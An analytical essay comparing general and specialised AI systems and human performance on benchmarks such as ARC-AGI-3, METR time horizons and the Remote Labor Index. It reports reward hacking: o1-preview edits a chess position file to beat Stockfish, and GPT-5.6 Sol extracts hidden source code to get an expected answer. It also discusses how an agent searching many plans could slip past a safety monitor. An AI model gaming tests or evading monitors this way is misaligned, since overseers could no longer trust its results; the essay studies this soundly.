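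General language models have mostly learned chess from text, and in 2025 they still played it badly. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for such models that August, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, put its strength at around 1,200 on the Elo scale, which is typical of a casual player. Stockfish's rating is around 3,600. If the two ratings are comparable, the Elo formula gives o3 an expected score of

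1 ÷ (1 + 10^(2,400/400))

or about one point in a million games. Newer models may be much better. But a general model with access to a computer doesn't need to play well, since it can run Stockfish.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

Specialised programs can also have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to beat it, using the same kind of training as AlphaZero, except that the attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but in games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

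The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early and lose on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and training it took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained another attacker, which learned to let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

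Searching ahead gives KataGo only limited protection. The second attacker won 95.7% of games when the defended KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a level of search that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move without the rule against early passing.

The attacker isn't good at Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses easily to amateurs. Human experts can also learn the ring trick and use it against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

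KataGo learned by playing against itself, and those games seldom included plans that fail against any sensible opponent. Its developer therefore added positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this made attacks harder but did not stop them. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined more than 65,000 positions per move. People easily handle the positions in these attacks.

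This is good evidence that excellent average play doesn't guarantee good play in the worst case. It is weaker evidence against specialisation, because nobody has shown that a general model of the same strength would be harder to fool. Wang and colleagues expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because the programs train against an opponent that is trying to win. If that expectation is right, many other systems, including general ones, probably have similar weaknesses.

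### Mathematics

In mathematics, specialised systems led general ones only briefly. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and one solution took three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.

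A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold. They read the problems in ordinary English and kept to the contestants' time limit. By November 2026 Claude, also a general model, had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Specialised training may still have contributed to these results, because developers train general models heavily on mathematics. The models also often use the most specialised part of AlphaProof's approach, which is to write proofs in Lean and have its kernel check them. But broad knowledge and skills probably help more in mathematics than in chess. Someone proving a theorem may need an idea from a distant field or a quick computer experiment, whereas knowledge of other subjects hardly improves a chess player's moves.

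### Protein design

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes a test of a general model in a field that had relied mostly on specialised ones. GPT-6.2 had to design small proteins that bind to a chosen spot on a larger one, which is often the first step towards a drug. It designed their shapes using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that a partner company made 322 of the designs and that 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to their targets. All five targets had at least one successful design, but one target accounted for 18 of the 35 and another for only one.

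Specialised models were still essential in this experiment. One chose the amino acid sequence for each shape, and two others identified which designs were promising enough to make. The 10.9% success rate therefore applies to all the models combined. To measure GPT-6.2's own contribution, researchers could give the same specialised models shapes from another source and test the resulting designs on the same five targets.

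凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this result with the 19% success rate in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. With this many designs, luck is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two experiments used partly different targets, so they don't show that RFdiffusion is nearly twice as good.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 received a known structure and only had to write a new amino acid sequence for it. Between 62% and 85% of these designs bound to their targets. This task is easier because someone had already found a structure that works.

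OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones on computer tests. The results vary enormously from one task to the next.

| Task | OpenAI model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding how a small molecule fits into a protein, first test | 93% | 50% |
| The same, second test | 92% | 60% |
| Designing a protein around a required feature | 43.7% | 27.8% |
| Predicting a protein's shape from its chain (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 |

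GPT-6.2 produced the first two results, and unreleased OpenAI models produced the last two. On the third task, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than the specialised model. OpenAI warns that some scores may partly reflect memorisation, since the test structures were public. In the last row, the general model does much worse than the specialised one on the task AlphaFold was built for.

An earlier project by Anthropic got better laboratory results by relying more on specialised models. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude found binding proteins for 14 of 15 targets, with success rates of roughly 22% to 35%, by running many of the tools that protein designers already use. Its instructions, which were as long as a short book, specified which tools to use, when to distrust them and how to choose among the results. The main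 run took 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips. Claude's contribution was to coordinate the work, and Horsman thinks this could open up protein design to non-experts.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems should keep outperforming general ones. A specialised system can devote all its limited resources to one task, while training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. They conclude that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

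The argument about resources is reasonable, but the theorem adds little to it. The theorem averages over all possible problems, almost all of which have no pattern and never need solving. Real tasks have a lot in common, so training on one can help with another. Developers of general models can also spread the cost of training over millions of customers, so they can spend far more on it than a small protein laboratory can. Specialisation therefore helps most when a task has plenty of its own data and little in common with other tasks.

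### Whether narrow systems would be safer

If specialised systems could deliver most of the benefits, people might not need to build powerful general agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and a deadline. In drug development, for example, one service might propose molecules, another might estimate their toxicity, and people could choose which to test. Some services would develop new services, so progress could accelerate without any single system improving itself.

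A service that only has to rank 1,000 molecules by Friday gains little from acquiring resources or continuing to run after the deadline. Much of the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power therefore doesn't apply to it. Claude's protein project partly resembles Drexler's picture, because each specialised model did one step and then stopped. But a general agent chose the steps, which is partly why the project worked well.

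In a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*), Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that ability will stay spread out. He imagines a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. The closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. He understood better than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computers, yet he lost most of his funding within a few years. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

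Yudkowsky replied that the important factors are how quickly a system's output improves the system itself and whether early gains make later ones easier. He thought this explained why human brains came to dominate the planet and Engelbart's team didn't. An AI that improves its own thinking could be more like the brain, because it wouldn't have to wait for people to learn new tools.

The evidence since then is mixed. A single general method, training a large network on huge amounts of text and then on many tasks, has produced abilities that people once expected to need separate programs. This counts against the idea that each ability needs its own collection of insights. But the developers of these models still depend on a large community. Claude needed protein tools that other researchers had built, and OpenAI published its protein results only three months after Anthropic's, a lead that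 gives a company little time to get far ahead of the others.

Some proposals would limit general systems without requiring every system to be narrow. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is very capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under suitable safety rules, and would prevent companies from building systems with all three, partly through legal limits on computing power.

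This rule would allow most of the specialised systems described above. It is harder to apply to a general model, because its autonomy depends largely on its harness. The same model may answer questions in a chat window and, with a different harness, run a laboratory project for a week. A regulator would have to control what customers build around the model as well as the model itself.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a general AI system without agency, called "Scientist AI". One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part is meant to have goals for the world. The system could help with research and check the plans of ordinary AI agents, for example by blocking any plan with more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm.

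This would be very useful if the system were accurate, but its estimates would become a proxy once an agent started searching for plans that pass. Suppose that one in every 10,000 plans submitted is dangerous but wrongly approved. An agent that submits ten plans will probably not find one of these, but an agent that submits a million will find about 100. Similarly, KataGo's network was accurate in ordinary games, but another program found errors by searching for them. The system's estimates would therefore have to stay accurate for plans that an agent had selected because they passed.

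### The pressure to build agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would be hard to maintain. Someone has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its system act directly will usually be faster and cheaper. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, what to compute and which tools to use.

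AlphaZero is a small example of the second advantage. Choosing which moves to focus on let it beat a program that examined almost 900 times as many positions. But AlphaZero made these choices only within a board game, and choosing what to calculate is very different from wanting to control the world. Gwern's argument therefore gives good reason to expect systems to make more of their own decisions, but not to expect those decisions to serve ambitious goals.

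The financial pressure is harder to avoid. When specialised systems are clearly better, as they are at predicting protein shapes, people can keep using them and lose nothing. In mathematics, people who used only AlphaProof would have missed most of the past year's progress. A company or country that chose narrow systems in such a field would need its rivals to do the same.

Narrow systems can also be harmful. The hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs did widespread harm without any general ability. Narrow systems can also be misused. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes changing a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it sought them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents. The program was as good at finding toxic molecules as at avoiding them, and confining it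 to chemistry did not prevent this.

The distinction between narrow and general systems is also becoming less useful for controlling access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design projects. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. If a general model can rebuild a specialised tool, restricting that tool protects people only as long as the general model's safeguards work.

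### Keeping optimisation inside one domain

*Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, compares very strong optimisation to electricity. The energy in a power line could kill people if it escaped, but engineers understand wires well enough to know that it will stay inside them. Dovetail hypothesises that people could make optimisation less dangerous by learning to confine it in the same way, so that a system steers one part of the world extremely well without steering the rest.

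A system limited to one domain must still have some effect outside it to be useful. A thermostat may slightly warm the flat next door, but it isn't set to keep that flat at any particular temperature, so it does nothing to compensate if the neighbour opens a window. One possible test is therefore to disturb something outside a system's domain and see whether the system acts to correct it.

The Go program KataGo can only place stones or pass, while general agents have more options. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues gave language models access to a computer and asked them to beat the chess engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position to make Stockfish appear to be losing. Its goal was still only to win a game of chess, so a narrow goal isn't enough to confine a system that can act outside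 the game.

Restricting what a system can do, as KataGo's interface does, is the simplest way to confine it. But many of the tasks people want AI to do, such as running a company's software or managing a research project, require much wider access. Dovetail's proposal would be most valuable for systems with that access, but nobody has shown how to make it work for them.

Engineers can calculate the voltage at which a wire's insulation will fail, but they have no comparable theory for the behaviour of a large neural network. Testing individual disturbances can't replace such a theory, because the system may respond to one that nobody tried. Dovetail also notes that some systems may stay within their domain only temporarily. Very pure water can remain liquid well below freezing until something disturbs it, and then it freezes almost at once. An AI system might similarly stay within its domain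 for years, and its developers would need to know whether anything could cause it to leave.

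## Humans and machines on unfamiliar puzzles

Specialised training helps least on tasks that nobody foresaw, so some researchers test general ability by giving people and machines unfamiliar puzzles that need almost no knowledge. The best-known examples are the three ARC-AGI tests, which are based on François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests and awards prizes for solving them.

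People scored far higher than AI systems on each of the three tests when it appeared. By December 2026 the leading systems had overtaken the average person on all three, but their scores on the newest test depend heavily on what information they can keep between moves.

### Grids of coloured squares

Each task in ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as recolouring the largest shape red, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, published in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several steps. For example, a grid might contain a key that matches numbers of holes to colours, and the test-taker has to understand the key, count the holes in each shape and recolour it to match. The score on both tests is the percentage of tasks solved. The ARC Prize Foundation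 reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a task from the first test and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the design rule as "easy for humans, hard for AI", but many people fail these tasks. In an independent study of ARC-AGI-1, 1,729 online workers averaged 76% on one set of tasks and 64% on another, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Each task in the second set went to ten workers, and at least one of the ten solved it in 99% of cases. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 people and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%.

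Machines did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, and in 2024 GPT-4o still scored only 5%. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing, it reached 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The following April, o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

AI systems largely solved ARC-AGI-2 in less than two years. The best score in the 2025 competition was 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). In the 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These systems must run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the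 competition's public leaderboard, using an open language model on four graphics cards for 12 hours. Several agents write programs that turn the first grid into the second and test them on the examples. Another agent then checks and revises their answers.

The teams built these systems for this test, so part of the skill belongs to the designers. The format is also no longer new. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC-AGI material in training. A developer can also have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. A fresh puzzle is then no longer very unfamiliar, and a high score is weaker evidence of how the system would cope with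 something really new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched on 25 March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games. The player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, a new player has to find out which part of the picture the keys control, what the guards do and what completes a level. The easy first level introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine it with others.

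The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some opening levels. They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than separate programs for each. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the games and made the other 110 harder and different.

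The score measures how quickly a player learns, as well as whether they finish. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *h* is the number of actions the median person needed and *a* is the number the player took. If the median person needs 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it scores 1%. No level can count for more than 115%. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for five fifteenths. The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

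An overall score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that an AI solved 60% of the games. An AI that matches the median person on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth gets 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the median person on each gets only 25%.

The heavy penalty for extra actions is meant to discourage trial and error. In a 2025 preview contest, the winning entry was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried as many of them as it could. It completed 18 levels but scored only 12.58%.

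### What "humans solve 100%" means

To test how well people do, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at each game. Staff asked them to finish after about 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Altogether, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

The foundation kept a game only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The claim is true partly because the foundation revised or dropped the games that people couldn't solve, and it doesn't mean that anyone could solve them all.

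ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. All ten players solved one game, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Across all the games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and in 15 games most players failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

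Some of these people could probably have done better. Many players gave up long before the time limit, and half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. The $5 bonus gave players a reason to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. The foundation excluded sessions in which people had barely tried, but the remaining players could still give up early.

The median used for scoring is more demanding than the 42% suggests because it includes only people who completed the level, so on a hard level it is the median of a few good players. The foundation originally used the second-best player as the standard, but changed this because a single lucky run could set the standard for everyone.

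### From under 1% to 100%

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than eight months later, on 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%. The table gives scores for some models in between, with two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. The other uses the model developer's own memory features.

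| Reported | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

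ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with OpenAI's memory features and the most reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

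Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it made up as it played. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded a plan to lengthen one coloured part and shorten another. The note looks much like one a careful person might write.

But fewer moves don't necessarily mean less effort. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the scoring rule doesn't count thinking. A model can work through hundreds of possible moves before it makes one, while a person has about 20 minutes for the whole game. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that people and models can play similarly without forming the same ideas about the game. The result does show that Astra needs less experience of a new game than most people do, which is what the test was designed to measure.

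### What a player may remember

The two columns of scores are in dispute. The foundation refused to use any special harness for official results when it launched ARC-AGI-3, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need outside help with a new task. It also had some evidence that such help can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness seemed to supply a strategy that suited only some games.

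In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official set-up was distorting the results. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most about 40 screens. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. Neither setting contains information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its own products.

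In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said he would still forbid a harness that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings that any customer can use. He accepted that this makes it harder to compare companies fairly, as long as they report the settings and the cost. The headline comparison with Claude Opus 5 was unfair because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games and the official 30.2% from harder, private ones.

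The foundation now publishes both results. For GPT-6 Astra it also varied how much reasoning the model did.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. In the standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps, while it discards private reasoning.

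Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, concludes from these figures that the harness explains the result. The harness does explain most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. But GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July and scored only 38.3% on easier games, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the model. Constantin also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra's 62.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is still a very large improvement for a few months.

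Whether memory counts as outside help depends partly on what the human players had. They had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a few notes would also play badly. Letting a model keep its reasoning therefore makes its conditions more like the human ones. The conditions still differ, because a model can keep exact copies of dozens of earlier screens, each with 4,096 cells, and no person can remember images that precisely.

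Chollet's distinction between general memory and help designed for the test therefore seems about right. A tool for running code may be just as general as memory but, unlike memory, it doesn't belong in a comparison with people. In a third harness that allowed code to be run, Astra wrote small programs for the maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

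The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model manages when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Most people might not meet that standard either, but nobody has tested them under those conditions.

### What remains of the human lead

No model has yet scored 100% with the standard harness, and the best result is 81.2%. The competition systems, which run offline, score lower. Faisal puts the winning score on ARC-AGI-3 at 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remains unclaimed. But few people would score 100% either. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester is roughly right, all of these systems are well ahead of the average person, and they earned their scores on harder games.

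People are still much cheaper than the leading models. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses, roughly a twenty-sixth as much. Even this advantage may not last, because Frieder's competition system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using one graphics card for nine hours.

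That system had a lot of help, though. Its designer compressed the model to fit the card, trained it further, and told it how to test guesses about a game and save confirmed rules in files. The people in San Francisco had no preparation. It is probably fairest to compare them with a general model that has ordinary memory features and no special instructions, and people no longer lead in that comparison.

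Results from commercial games are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. However, the game is a sequel, so the model could have read a great deal about how to play the original.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can barely measure further improvement. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and small puzzle games are a narrow sample of those skills. The games' rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. By contrast, someone starting a new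 job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, and may never find out whether a decision was the best one.

The test is more informative when a machine fails it. A machine that can't learn a game that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes lacks some general ability, but one that can may still lack others. In spring 2026 the foundation called its human results "the receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. Astra's score removes that piece of evidence, but it doesn't show that AGI has arrived.

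The later models may also have been trained on similar games. The foundation can keep its private games secret, but it can't stop developers from studying the 25 public ones and training models on thousands of imitations, as they may have done with the earlier tests. The score alone wouldn't reveal this. Such training can't explain all the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in July came from changing two settings without any new training. A stronger check would be to give the same models a new kind of puzzle, in a format that was unpublished when they were trained.

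The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. People may not start with their usual large lead, because the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture depended on a construction that specialists had missed for more than twenty years, and most people have never invented anything comparable.

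## Humans and machines on real work

Puzzle games show how quickly a player learns, but paid work also requires background knowledge, a range of tools and a result that someone else will accept. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to this kind of work. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra in September as the likely start of AGI. Results on tests based on paid work vary widely. AI matches professionals in most comparisons on some tests, but on others the best model measured so far produces acceptable work less than one time in six.

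### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can.
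2. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. One way to write it is

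chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. To raise it to 80%, (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b* has to fall to one quarter.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, and extending the same curve gives the last two rows of the table.

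| Required chance of success | Task length for GPT-5, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

The horizon shrinks this much because human time is a weak guide to whether GPT-5 will succeed. If *b* were 2, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% would only halve the horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can recognise a good answer could rerun GPT-5 on the tasks where its results were mixed, but rerunning wouldn't help with the ones it always fails.

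A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean the model can replace two hours of an employee's work. METR's professionals come to each task as newcomers, so an experienced employee might finish it much faster. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR (2026) notes that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, but none of its tasks involves a conversation with a person.

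### Time horizons of the newest models

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

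Some press reports, including *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu, give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These figures are plausible, since the same formula gives a roughly tenfold drop when *b* is about 0.6, but it is doubtful that they were measured on Astra. METR's published list contained no GPT-6 model in August, just before Astra's release, and 12 hours is also METR's figure for the much older Opus 4.6. Someone may have attributed the Opus 4.6 result to Astra.

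*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a much lower figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it measures what Astra can do without writing out any reasoning, so it can't be used to check the 12-hour figure.

Other choices also affect the horizon. METR (2026) found that fixing one mistake in the curve-fitting cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon also depends heavily on how METR treats attempts to cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

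*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady growth in time horizons follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. That goes too far, because the horizons would stop growing if newer models stopped completing longer tasks. But METR's suite has so few long tasks that solving one more can move the estimate a lot.

In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. Models kept improving quickly on tasks that a program can check, but they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer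 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can deliver work that a client would pay for. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder, and include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the original work took more than 6,000 hours, or at least 25 per project on average, and clients paid about $600 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

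The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score means it completed 38 of the 240 projects acceptably.

That is a sixfold improvement in less than a year, but professionals still did better on more than four projects in five. In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier models' attempts but had crudely rounded prongs. In another, GPT-5.5 was asked to model and render a bathroom, and it delivered a malformed 3D model with an attractive picture made separately with an image generator.

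The testers gave the models a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. Including failed attempts, each acceptable project therefore cost at most about $950, compared with the $600 that clients paid on average. Someone would also have had to identify the 38 acceptable projects.

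The models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased, so a curve like METR's, in which success falls as tasks take people longer, doesn't fit. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. Human working time therefore seems a reasonable measure of difficulty for software but a poor one for the wider range of remote work.

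### Professional documents and office software

AI does far better on GDPval, another test of professional work. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. A second expert compares the model's result with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

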